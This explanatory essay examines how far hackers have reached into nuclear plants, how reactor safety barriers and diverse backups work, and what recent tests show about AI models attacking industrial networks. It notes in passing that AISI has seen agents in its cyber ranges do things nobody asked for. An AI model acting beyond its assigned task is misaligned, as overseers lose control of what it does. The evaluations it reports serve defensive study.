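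In March 2022, the US Justice Department charged four Russian government employees over years of attacks on the energy industry. The targets included the NRC and more than 3,300 people at over 500 companies and organisations, according to The National Law Review's *Russian Government Officials Charged with Hacking U.S. Energy Infrastructure*. In 2017, one deceptive email campaign succeeded against the operator of Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant in Kansas. Fortune (2022) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that the indictment describes access to the operator's business network but not to its industrial controls.

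No court has tested the indictment's allegations, because the four men are not in American custody. But prosecutors had little reason to play down the damage, so their statement that the hackers stopped at the business network is fairly good evidence. They also alleged a motive more worrying than document theft. According to Good Morning America, the Justice Department said that access to energy companies' systems would have let Russia damage those systems "at a future time of its choosing".

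**Kudankulam, 2019.** India's computer emergency team noticed malware in the systems of the country's nuclear operator on 4 September 2019, and the operator publicly confirmed it on 30 October. The malware was a spying tool called Dtrack. The operator said the infected computer belonged to a user of an internet-connected administrative network, which was isolated from the critical internal network (Rediff, 2019). The Kudankulam plant reported that its two reactors were running at the time at 1,000 and 600 megawatts without safety concerns (DNA India).

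The day before the confirmation, the plant had dismissed reports of a break-in as false and called an attack on its control system "impossible", according to Power Magazine. The Wire noted that this denial covered only the control system, which is probably not how most people read it. Pukhraj Singh, the analyst who had raised the alarm, wrote on Twitter that "extremely mission-critical targets" had been hit. *Kudankulam Cyber Attack Did Happen, Says NPCIL A Day After Denial*, from BloombergQuint, reported that he later said he meant the plant's IT network and not its controls. So the operator and its main critic agreed on how far the malware got. The following week, the plant described its critical systems as "air-gapped and impossible to hack" in a release that the law firm Morgan Lewis (2019) quoted. That claim is too strong, because the laptops and USB sticks people use to service an air-gapped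 system can carry malware into it.

### From "plants have been hacked" to "controls can be hacked"

The IAEA's Fuming Jiang was right that hackers have got into nuclear plants, but his statement would be true even if malware had infected only one payroll computer. In the three deliberate attacks above, the hackers reached email accounts or office computers, and at Davis-Besse a worm reached two monitoring systems. These incidents do not show that an outsider can operate a reactor's controls, because the hackers did not get past the barrier that protects those controls.

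Three attacks are too few to show that nobody can reach a reactor's controls. If, purely for illustration, an intruder on the office network had a 30 per cent chance of reaching the controls, three intruders in a row would still fail about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The record is therefore compatible with a risk that no regulator would tolerate. It is also unclear how hard the intruders tried. The Koreans believed that theirs wanted to cause a malfunction, but Dtrack was built for spying, and whoever used it may have got the information they wanted. The hardware between the networks is a better argument for a reactor's safety, because an inspector can examine it.

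Some critics reply that a successful intrusion into the controls would not appear in the record if nobody noticed it. The record certainly does omit incidents. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, had counted about two dozen cyber incidents in the nuclear sector since 1990, at least 11 of them malicious, but The Verge considered any such list very likely incomplete. American operators had to report attacks that affected safety, security or emergency preparedness to the NRC, but not attacks on ordinary IT systems. "We are absolutely undercounting," Robert Lee of Dragos told The Verge about incidents that don't affect safety. NS Energy adds that the industry keeps quiet about incidents, partly to avoid revealing weaknesses and partly because it worries about public opinion, and that regulators usually discuss gaps only with the operator concerned. In the Kudankulam case, the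 authorities had known about the incident for weeks before a stranger's tweet made it public.

However, most of this concerns office networks. Lee was talking about incidents unrelated to safety, and an attack that disturbed a reactor would be hard to hide from its operators, who would see pumps stop or the reactor trip. An intruder who has got in and is waiting could go unnoticed, and the Wolf Creek indictment describes this kind of access. It is quite plausible on an ordinary network but much harder behind a one-way gateway, because dormant malware there can't receive a command to act. It would need a trigger set in advance or a person on site. The reply is therefore a good reason to distrust any claim that plants have a clean record, but a weaker reason to think that someone is already inside the protected systems.

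### What better AI would change

A more capable AI model would help an attacker most where the barrier consists of software or of human judgement.

Software flaws are the clearest example of how AI could help an attacker. The attack on Korea Hydro relied on a flaw in a word processor that its makers did not know about. Finding such flaws takes skill and time, and an AI model that can find them reduces how much of both an attacker needs. It could also shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on those who have not installed it. Davis-Besse had left a patch uninstalled for six months, a delay that would be far riskier if attackers could study each new patch within hours. Firewalls also run on software, so a plant that relied on one to protect its controls could be vulnerable too.

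The hackers in the Korean and Kansas cases also had to deceive people. 38 North reports that the hackers in Korea probably took over retired employees' email accounts so that their messages came from names the recipients knew. AI can write thousands of such messages, each tailored to its recipient and without the clumsy language that used to give many of them away.

Attackers could also go through a supplier. A small engineering firm probably has weaker defences than the plant it serves, and it may hold drawings, have a connection to the plant or write software that the plant's own staff will eventually load onto the protected systems. Of the routes into those systems that AI might make easier, this one probably deserves the most attention, because the attackers' changes would arrive in software the operator wants. The attackers would still have to get those changes past the operator's checks,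 and they couldn't correct a mistake once the software was inside.

If the only link out of Level 4 is a transmitter, no data can come back in through it, so even an AI model that has found every flaw in the office network can't send anything to the reactor's protection system. Nor can it reprogram a relay that has no program. These barriers don't weaken as AI models improve, whereas firewalls and spam filters can.

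But AI could help an attacker find a connection across a supposed gap. At Davis-Besse, staff relied on a barrier without knowing that a consultant's line bypassed it. A person probing a company from outside might miss a forgotten connection like that, while software that can search continuously at low cost is more likely to find it. Better AI therefore makes it more urgent to trace the cables, which is tedious but needs no new technology.

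### Remote access in small reactors

Most of the reassurance so far depends on the reactor having staff on site. Small modular reactors may not, and specialists at Idaho National Laboratory are concerned about their automation, small crews and remote access. Lusk reports that smaller crews also give each operator broader authority over critical systems, so one stolen password or disloyal employee could do more damage. The designs also depend more on data transfer and international supply chains. The laboratory's Charlie Nickerson argues that "meeting checklists alone" won't prepare operators for adversaries who study a system and combine hacking with physical sabotage. The laboratory rehearses such combined attacks in a simulator, where a few cyberattacks on locks and sensors make a break-in possible.

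How much remote access weakens a reactor's defences depends on whether engineers elsewhere can control equipment or only monitor it. If they only monitor it, the plant can send them readings through a one-way gateway, and the reactor is no easier to reach than an older plant. If they need to change settings or start equipment, commands have to travel inwards, so the plant can't use a one-way gateway, at least for those functions. Protection then depends on passwords, encryption and software that checks who is sending the commands, which more skilled attackers may be able to defeat.

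In slides from 2026, NRC staff warn that remote access and autonomous operation "could jeopardize the current perimeter-based cybersecurity architecture", meaning the nested levels. They are studying an approach called zero trust, in which a system checks every user and device each time, even those already inside. An NRC research paper discusses whether this approach could replace the levels or should only supplement them. Zero trust can limit how far an intruder moves within a network, but if it replaced a one-way gateway, the plant would be relying on software instead of a physical barrier.

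Designers of new reactors can also plan for security before construction, whereas older plants had to fit their defences around existing equipment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) shows how designers of advanced reactors cooled by liquid sodium can sort systems into security zones by the importance of their functions, starting as early as the design of the individual systems. A designer could, for example, let a distant control room adjust the electricity output but give it no access to the system that shuts down and cools the reactor. Before accepting a claim that a small reactor "can be hacked remotely", a reader would need to know which of those systems accepts commands from outside.

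## What it would take to turn access into a loss of cooling

Suppose an attacker has got past these barriers and can operate a plant's ordinary controls, which run the feedwater, the turbine and the condenser. The fuel is still under water, and the safety systems are separate. For the fuel to overheat, five things have to go wrong:

1. The plant loses its normal cooling.
2. Automatic protection fails, either to shut the reactor down or to start the emergency cooling.
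3. The independent backups fail as well.
4. The operators can't do the job by hand, or don't realise that they need to.
5. All this lasts for hours, until too much of the water around the fuel has boiled away.

An attacker with access to the ordinary controls could probably cause a loss of normal cooling, which plants sometimes lose even without an attack. Stopping the remaining cooling too would be much harder, because it involves equipment that those controls don't run.

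Operators would have hours to respond if the reactor had shut down and had no leak. They would have far less time if there were a large leak or the reactor failed to shut down, so plants don't rely on people to start the shutdown or the emergency cooling.

Stopping a reactor is easier to guarantee than cooling it. In a pressurized water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the magnets lose power, the rods fall in and the chain reaction stops. The fuel still produces decay heat, though, and removing it takes water and usually electricity, so the same power failure makes the reactor harder to cool.

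Operators can make up for a lot of failed equipment if they know what is happening. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back. About half the core melted. An attacker who could falsify readings would hope to cause a similar mistake, but the false readings would have to agree with one another and with instruments on separate circuits. Blank screens would help an attacker less. On 7 March 2008, a set of control-room displays at Turkey Point, a plant in Florida, stopped updating and rebooting didn't help, according to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008), but the reactor kept running at full power.

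### From a shutdown to a radiation release

If the plant loses its normal cooling and everything else works, the reactor shuts down and the owner loses money. Joe Weiss, a control-systems consultant, estimated that replacement power costs a utility about $1 million a day (Krebs, 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*).

Lasting equipment damage is worse for the owner but doesn't necessarily expose anyone to radiation. Manufacturers build the largest turbines and transformers to order, so a replacement can take a year or more. Someone with access to the ordinary controls might be able to cause such damage, although large machines usually have their own protective devices.

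A radiation release requires the fuel to overheat and radioactive material to escape the containment building. The meltdown at Three Mile Island ruined the reactor, but most of the material stayed inside the building and the release was small.

Other industries may have fewer safeguards between a computer fault and a death. Krebs describes a fuel pipeline near Bellingham, Washington, that ruptured in June 1999, killing two children and an 18-year-old. A computer failure just before the rupture had locked out the control room, so technicians couldn't relieve the pressure.

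### Browns Ferry and Hatch

On 19 August 2006, both of the pumps that circulate water through the core of reactor 3 at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, stopped at once. Excessive data traffic on a network inside the plant had frozen their controllers. Too little water was then moving through the core for the power it was producing, which can make a boiling water reactor unstable. The operators shut the reactor down by hand from 40 per cent power, as the plant's procedures required. The NRC (2007) wrote in a letter to two members of Congress that all the safety systems had worked as designed.

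Nobody conclusively established where the traffic came from. The NRC was confident it was not an attack, because the network had no connection to anything outside the plant and the controllers had no remote access. According to Electricity Forum's *2006 Shutdown Spurs Call For Investigation of Nuclear Cybersecurity*, Congressmen Bennie Thompson and James Langevin had "deep reservations" about the NRC's reluctance to investigate. NRC staff had reasoned that the failed system was not a safety system and that the operator had ruled out an external attack.

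The NRC was probably right on the question of an attack, provided the network really was isolated. Some doubt about that is reasonable, because in May 2008 the US Government Accountability Office reported that the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had linked its internet-connected corporate network to systems that controlled power production. That finding was about the company as a whole, so it does not contradict the NRC on this network. But the congressmen were right that a fault outside the safety systems can affect safety. The NRC (2007) had told operators in an information notice that the event "unnecessarily challenged the plant safety systems". Staff at Browns Ferry disconnected the pump controllers from the network before they restarted the reactor.

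The shutdown at the Hatch plant in Georgia, on the same day as the frozen displays at Turkey Point, began when an engineer updated software on a computer in the business network that collected data from one of the plant's control systems. The update synchronized data between the two systems, so when the office computer rebooted, it reset the control system too. Reactor 2 shut down automatically from full power and stayed off for 48 hours.

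Accounts differ on whether the level of the water that cools the fuel really fell. Krebs writes that the safety systems mistook missing data for a drop, but the notice that reached the NRC within three hours describes a real one. The feedwater had stopped, and the level was still falling when two emergency systems started automatically. They restored it after it had fallen to about 90 inches (2.3 metres) above the top of the fuel. The notice is probably right about the water, because the plant was reporting measured levels. Krebs wrote three months later and could say more about the cause.

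The flow from one of the two emergency systems swung up and down until the operators switched that system to manual control. This hardly mattered, because the plant had a second system and people who could intervene, but it shows that backups can malfunction when they are needed.

A spokeswoman for the operating company told Krebs that its technicians had already found the two-way connection while looking for weaknesses but hadn't yet fixed it. The engineer who installed the update didn't know what it would do. Weiss concluded that if such an event can happen by accident, "it can probably be caused intentionally and be a whole lot worse." It is hard to dispute that someone could cause one intentionally, but a much worse outcome at Hatch would also have required the emergency systems to fail, and the reset did not affect them.

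### Backups that fail together

Three or four backups provide less protection if one cause can disable them all. In January 2008, staff at Wolf Creek, the Kansas plant whose business network Russian hackers later entered, found gas in a section of pipe that fed four emergency cooling pumps. The plant had to count all four pumps as out of action for 27 minutes, until workers had vented the pipe. Its engineers later worked out that the pumps would have run anyway, and the plant withdrew its report of the event.

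An example with invented figures shows how much a shared cause of failure matters. Suppose a plant has three backups, and each fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now suppose that 5 per cent of each backup's failures have a common cause that disables all three. The chance of a failure of that kind is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as high. Engineers write the share of common-cause failures as β (beta). With p for the chance that one backup fails and n for the number of backups, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

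P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Adding identical backups shrinks only the second term, which was already tiny. To reduce the first term, the plant needs a backup that the common cause can't affect.

| Backups | Chance that all fail on one demand |
|---|---|
| Three, fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three identical, 5% of failures common-cause | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Four identical, 5% of failures common-cause | about 1 in 2,000 |
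| Three identical, plus one of an unrelated design | about 1 in 200,000 |

The last row assumes that the unrelated backup also fails once in 100 demands and shares no cause with the others.

Real estimates are more complicated because some common causes disable two backups and spare the third, and analysts have more detailed models for that. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) derives American figures from plant records for 2006 to 2020, with separate values for pumps, valves, diesel generators and other equipment. For some equipment, there is very little data. Only five pressurised water plants had more than one steam-driven auxiliary feedwater pump, and those pumps had no common-cause failures in the period and at most one independent failure. The estimates for them therefore stayed close to their starting values. According to a report for the NRC, uncertainties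 in such models can also make the danger of common-cause failure look larger than it is.

All of this concerns wear, mistakes and bad luck. An attacker who could make the same change in three identical systems would create the common cause deliberately. For that attack, β is in effect 1, so the chance of losing all three systems is the chance that the attacker succeeds in making the change.

### Why regulators want a different kind of backup

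Three pumps rarely wear out on the same day, but three computers running the same program will make the same mistake in the same unforeseen situation. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), guidance for the staff who review digital safety systems, explains that engineers can fully test only the simplest ones, because the rest have too many possible ways to fail. It adds that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely a common-cause failure is. So nobody has a trustworthy number to replace the 5 per cent for software. The reviewers also have to consider the opposite fault, in which safety equipment starts up and disturbs a plant that was running normally.

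Since regulators can't rely on a probability, they ask for a backup that works differently. The concern predates the software. In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor makers to examine their designs for common-cause failures. The NRC's 1993 policy on digital systems said that if such a failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing either that function or another that would serve the same purpose. The control room also needs displays and controls independent of the digital system, so that operators can start the critical safety functions by hand.

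The policy doesn't prescribe a technology. A hard-wired switch with its own wire to the equipment it starts is the simplest way to satisfy the policy, because the switch contains no software that could have the same fault.

In 2023 the Commission relaxed the requirement. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, a plant must have a diverse backup only if the common-cause failure is a significant risk and the applicant hasn't shown that other measures deal with it. Applicants may also propose a different approach to the manual controls if their design is as safe without them. The relaxed rule is sensible for a reactor whose fuel stays cool with very little equipment. But whether a failure is a significant risk depends partly on how likely it is, which ordinary analysis can't determine.

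The NRC's reviewers are concerned with hidden design flaws, and other rules cover sabotage. The diverse backup still helps against an attacker, who would have to learn a second system and find a way into it. If the backup is hard-wired, the attacker couldn't get into it over a network.

### Fukushima Daiichi

When an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake also cut off the plant's outside power, and the diesel generators started as they should have. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami some 14 metres high came over defences designed for less than half that height.

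Seawater flooded most of the generators, the switchgear that distributed their power and the pumps that carried heat to the sea. At reactors 1 and 2 it also disabled the batteries, so the operators lost their lights and instruments. They brought in car batteries to power a few gauges, and crews later pumped in water from fire engines. The fuel in reactor 1 began to melt within hours. Steam-driven pumps helped cool reactor 3 for about a day and a half and reactor 2 for almost three days before their fuel melted too. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

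One generator kept supplying power, and staff used it to save reactors 5 and 6. It stood higher than most of the others and was cooled by air instead of seawater. Those differences helped more than another generator in a basement would have.

A cyberattack would leave most of this equipment intact, so staff could disconnect the computers and try to start the pumps by hand. But an attacker is more dangerous than a wave in one respect, because they can choose when to strike, such as during a storm that has already brought down the power lines.

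After the accident, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel if all the installed equipment failed. The industry also set up two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, to send more. A diesel pump on a trailer isn't controlled through the plant's network, so it is a good defence against hackers, although plants didn't buy it for that purpose.

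### The work behind Stuxnet and TRITON

The best-known case of computer sabotage damaged nuclear equipment, but not a reactor. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran until many broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed up to about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those at the site. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

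Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. Its makers needed years of work and a replica to practise on because they had to know how fast the centrifuges turned, how much strain they could bear and what their operators expected to see. The cost is not public, but few organisations could have paid for a secret copy of part of an enrichment plant. The knowledge was also of little use elsewhere, and someone who understood the centrifuges perfectly would have to start again with a reactor's cooling system. How much of that work AI could do is a separate question.

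The 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant came closer to what a reactor's designers fear. The malware, called TRITON, targeted the plant's safety controllers, which do the same job as the reactor protection system in a nuclear plant. According to later accounts, the intruders had been in the company's network since 2014. They had to understand a specialised controller well enough to write their own software for it, and they probably bought one to experiment with. Reporters found second-hand parts for that model on eBay for about $40,000, so the hardware was a small part of the expense. In March 2022, the US charged a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute over the attack.

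In June 2017 part of the plant stopped. Staff looked for an equipment fault, found no malware and restarted. It stopped again in August, and investigators discovered the intrusion. An error by the attackers had led their software to cause an inconsistency inside the controllers, and a built-in check then put the controllers into their safe state and halted the process.

The attackers almost certainly didn't want those shutdowns, since there were easier ways to stop production. Tampering with the safety controllers makes most sense as preparation for an accident that the controllers would otherwise have prevented.

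TRITON is the best evidence that attackers can reach a safety system, since they got their own code into one. They did it over a kind of network connection that a nuclear plant with a one-way gateway doesn't have. Even after three years in the company's network, they made a mistake on the live plant that gave them away. Equipment that stops the process when something may be wrong is very good at exposing such mistakes. It protects a reactor less completely than a chemical process, because a reactor still needs cooling after it stops.

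### Cutting off the power from outside

An attacker could also black out the surrounding grid without attacking the plant itself. The reactor would shut down, and the diesel generators would start. The nuclear fuel would be in danger only if the blackout outlasted the diesel supply or the generators failed during it. American plants typically keep about a week's worth of diesel on site and can have more delivered, and grid operators give nuclear plants priority when restoring power.

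No plant has lost all outside power as often as Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine, the largest in Europe, which Russian forces seized in March 2022. By October 2025, the IAEA had counted ten such losses. Most lasted hours or days, but the tenth began on 23 September 2025 and lasted a month. Fighting had damaged the lines, and repair crews could work on them only after both sides agreed to local ceasefires. Diesel generators ran the pumps that cooled the fuel throughout the outage. The plant had already lost its main source of cooling water in June 2023, when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam drained the reservoir beside it. Staff had drilled wells to replace that supply.

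A cyberattack would normally leave the power lines intact, so power should return much sooner than it did there. But Zaporizhzhia's six reactors had produced no electricity since September 2022, so by the time of the long outage they gave off very little decay heat. If the generators had failed, staff would probably have had days or weeks to find another way to cool the fuel. At a reactor running at full power when the grid went down, they might have had only hours.

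## What AI models have done in tests on industrial equipment

In May 2026 an AI model completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no earlier model had managed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable models, built the simulation and named it Cooling Tower. The seven-step attack takes place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defences. AISI describes the range as focused on operational technology but doesn't say that it represents a nuclear plant, and the name doesn't settle the question because coal-fired stations also have cooling towers.

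### The British cyber ranges

The model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which failed to complete Cooling Tower when AISI first tested it in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

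To succeed, the model had to complete the whole attack without human help. It could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. AISI describes its ranges as small, undefended enterprise networks where the attacker already has initial access. Nobody was monitoring the network, there was no security software to block the attack, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

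With only ten attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The exact rate matters less if an attacker can keep trying. At 30 per cent per attempt, five attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83). But this assumes that nobody notices the failures. At a plant with someone on watch, staff might notice the first clumsy attempt and prevent any more.

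The April version had stalled on ordinary IT, so the newer version must have become better at it. The difficulty of the industrial steps is much less clear, because the April version may never have reached them.

AISI also measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. Its estimate the previous November was a doubling every 8 months, or almost threefold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. However, only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set can no longer measure the best models properly. The tasks cover general hacking skills, not the running of a plant.

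AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no industrial equipment, but it is much better protected than the earlier ranges. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, without deliberately adding a way for attackers to get through. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research area. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time and cost as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

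| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network, 32 steps) | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial, 7 steps) | Mythos Preview, April version | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
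| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A more important problem was a set-up error that let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without passwords. AISI plans to fix this and to test models from both outside and inside the network. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no staff to respond to alerts, and one of the stronger Windows protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with attacks.

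Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the results are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He said they are also not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems a fair reading. Many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, though they are also larger and messier, and some have people monitoring them.

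For industrial sites, Zero Energy matters mainly because an intruder often has to get through the office network before reaching the industrial equipment. The ordinary IT systems that stopped Mythos Preview in April would probably not stop the newest models for long.

AISI's tests left out human defenders, and a Chinese group has tried to recreate some of the pressure defenders would apply. In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 computers. Some of the networks contained security software or honeypots, which are decoys that give an intruder away. The best system used GPT-5.5, the model that had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. It solved 31.7 per cent of the tasks inside the networks when told only where to enter, and 46.3 per cent when given concrete hints. The systems sometimes got round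 the defences, but they also set off decoys and left warning signs. GPT-5.5 is older than the Astra models, so the percentages are probably out of date. The finding that the systems left signs of their presence is more useful, because AISI's ranges did not penalise them for doing so.

### Booz Allen's model factory

On 6 October 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen published a study of how AI models behaved on real machines in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, that stood in for a factory. The laboratory had hundreds of devices, including PLCs, operator screens, a motor and a robotic arm, on a network with separate office, intermediate and production zones. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek account of the study, reports, citing The Register, that Booz Allen used two advanced models from leading companies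 and declined to name them.

The models received the boundaries of the network segments and, according to InfoCom, some general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or specialist advice on industrial systems. They achieved all eight objectives that Booz Allen set. In one run a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the industrial control zone in just over 16 minutes. In a separate test, a model found the robotic arm, gained administrative control and moved it within minutes.

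People had to approve some of these actions, but accounts differ on which ones. Help Net Security mentions approval only before actions with physical effects. InfoCom says the models also needed approval before exploiting any weakness, as does Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion piece about the study. Requiring approval was sensible, since AISI has seen agents in its own ranges do things nobody asked for. But if a person checked every exploit, we can't tell from the study how often the models would have broken something or been detected when acting unsupervised.

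Firewalls, separation between network zones and security software on individual computers delayed some of the models' actions and blocked others. One controller at first rejected a command to stop. In another run, a setting that put a motor under local control prevented the model from starting it remotely. In many cases, though, the models changed their method or found another route, so the defences mostly just delayed them. At a real factory, that delay would help only if someone was there to notice the attempt and respond.

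The models were good at recovering from their own mistakes. In one test, a model altered the wrong version of an operator's display, saw that the screens in use had not changed, corrected its approach, and took over the display. It also found that one supervisory computer already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the model had identified. From that computer, an intruder might be able to interfere with a process while showing its operators false readings. Eurasia Review notes that the model inferred this possibility and that nobody demonstrated it on a real operator.

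This is the most worrying part of the study for plants that depend on operators to correct faults, and it resembles what the makers of Stuxnet did. But all the readings in this laboratory could come through one computer, whereas a nuclear plant has some instruments on separate circuits.

The laboratory also had some of the weaknesses that make real industrial networks easy to attack. The models mostly used the devices' own commands and default passwords, and much of the equipment did little to check who was sending the commands. These conditions are fairly realistic for a neglected factory or a small waterworks. Booz Allen called the results preliminary and said the consequences at a real site would depend on its layout, equipment and mechanical safeguards. The company also chose the objectives and the environment, and it is hard to know how much the perfect score depended on those choices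 until another group repeats the test with different equipment.

### Flaws that nobody planted

An attacker who can't rely on default passwords may have to find an unknown flaw. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that in other Booz Allen tests, nine leading models scored near the maximum when the company had planted a flaw for them to find. All nine scored zero when the flaw was a real one they hadn't seen before, in a large piece of working software.

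A gap that wide is a good reason to ask whether the weakness in any test was planted. The zero may not be a lasting limit, however. The security company Irregular, which tests models on real software and hardware, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 per cent at each of those levels. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human labels of difficulty are a rough guide at best.

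The small computers inside industrial equipment have been harder for AI to attack than ordinary software. Forescout, which sells security for such equipment, tried AI on industrial controllers and concluded that the barrier was "high today". But once the AI had its first piece of code running on a controller, it produced several working follow-up programs within minutes. Forescout expects it to become easier to adapt an attack from one controller to a related one, so unusual equipment would offer less protection than it used to.

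### Rebuilding what people had already done

After an attack, defenders often receive only a written description of what happened, and they have to rebuild the attack before they can check whether their new protections would stop it. This can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Loc Truong and his team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, built an agent called ALOHA to do it faster, using Anthropic's Claude.

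Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes a summer 2025 test in which researchers used Claude Sonnet 4, now an old AI model, to attack a model water treatment plant. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory operates the model plant for the US government's cybersecurity agency. A person described the attack in plain English, and the researchers had prepared software tools that let Claude act on the network more easily. When one of these tools failed, Claude switched to another known method of getting the same result.

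PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) says that defending against an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours instead of weeks. Anthropic says the three hours were spent rebuilding the attack, and defending against it may include more work. The "weeks" figure is an estimate of how long people would have taken, and PNNL didn't time a human team on the same job. AFCEA, an American association for military communications professionals, quotes a PNNL researcher on a different task, checking and assembling an attacker's known methods, which had taken a person 20 to 30 days and took ALOHA about an hour.

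The water-plant test measured how quickly AI can turn a description of an attack into a working reproduction. Success meant reproducing the attack's steps in a closed environment and using them to test defences, which is the right goal for a defender. The description already contained the route into the waterworks, so the test didn't measure whether the model could have found one by itself. An attacker who wanted to copy a well-documented attack might get similar help, but would have to build their own tools and adapt the attack to a plant with different equipment.

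The same difficulty affects Claroty's claim to have repeated half a year's refrigeration research in 28 minutes with AI. The two amounts of work probably aren't comparable, because someone who repeats research can skip the ideas that led nowhere. If they were comparable, the AI would have been roughly 2,200 times as fast, since half a year of full-time work for one person is about 1,000 hours.

Ynet adds that Claroty needed only modest computing resources, but it doesn't name the equipment or say how much of the earlier work the AI could see. Food & Drink Business reports that Claroty's researchers found flaws in two widely used refrigeration controllers that could let an attacker interfere with the cooling while the system still showed normal temperatures. The makers have since released fixes. If the 28-minute experiment concerned the same controllers, and the AI could read the published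 findings or had learned them in training, it would have relied largely on known results rather than discovering the flaws itself.

The claim comes without a full description of the experiment, so it is best read as evidence that AI can quickly repeat specialist work on refrigeration controllers when the user knows what to ask for. That ability is still useful to an attacker, because owners often take months to install fixes.

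### Who ran the tests

Most of the tests on industrial equipment come from companies that profit when customers worry about attacks. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity, and it announced a product to counter attacks by AI in September 2026, a month before it published the factory study. Claroty describes itself in *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) as a protection company for "cyber-physical systems", which are computers connected to machinery. Forescout, Irregular and Frenos are also security companies. Frenos's widely reported study scored written attack plans that the models never carried out, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

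AISI and PNNL are public bodies and don't sell protection against cyberattacks. Liu and colleagues work at Fudan University in Shanghai. Anthropic sells the model that PNNL used, so it benefits if people think the model is powerful and helps defenders.

A company's commercial interest is more likely to affect which tests it runs and which numbers it puts in the headline than whether its measurements are right. Specialists in industrial security own the equipment and know how to test it, and Booz Allen did publish the result in which nine models scored zero. But in the factory study, "sixteen minutes" is more memorable than the motor that wouldn't start remotely. AISI has no such commercial interest, so its results deserve more weight, although they are less informative about machinery.

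### Speed and expertise

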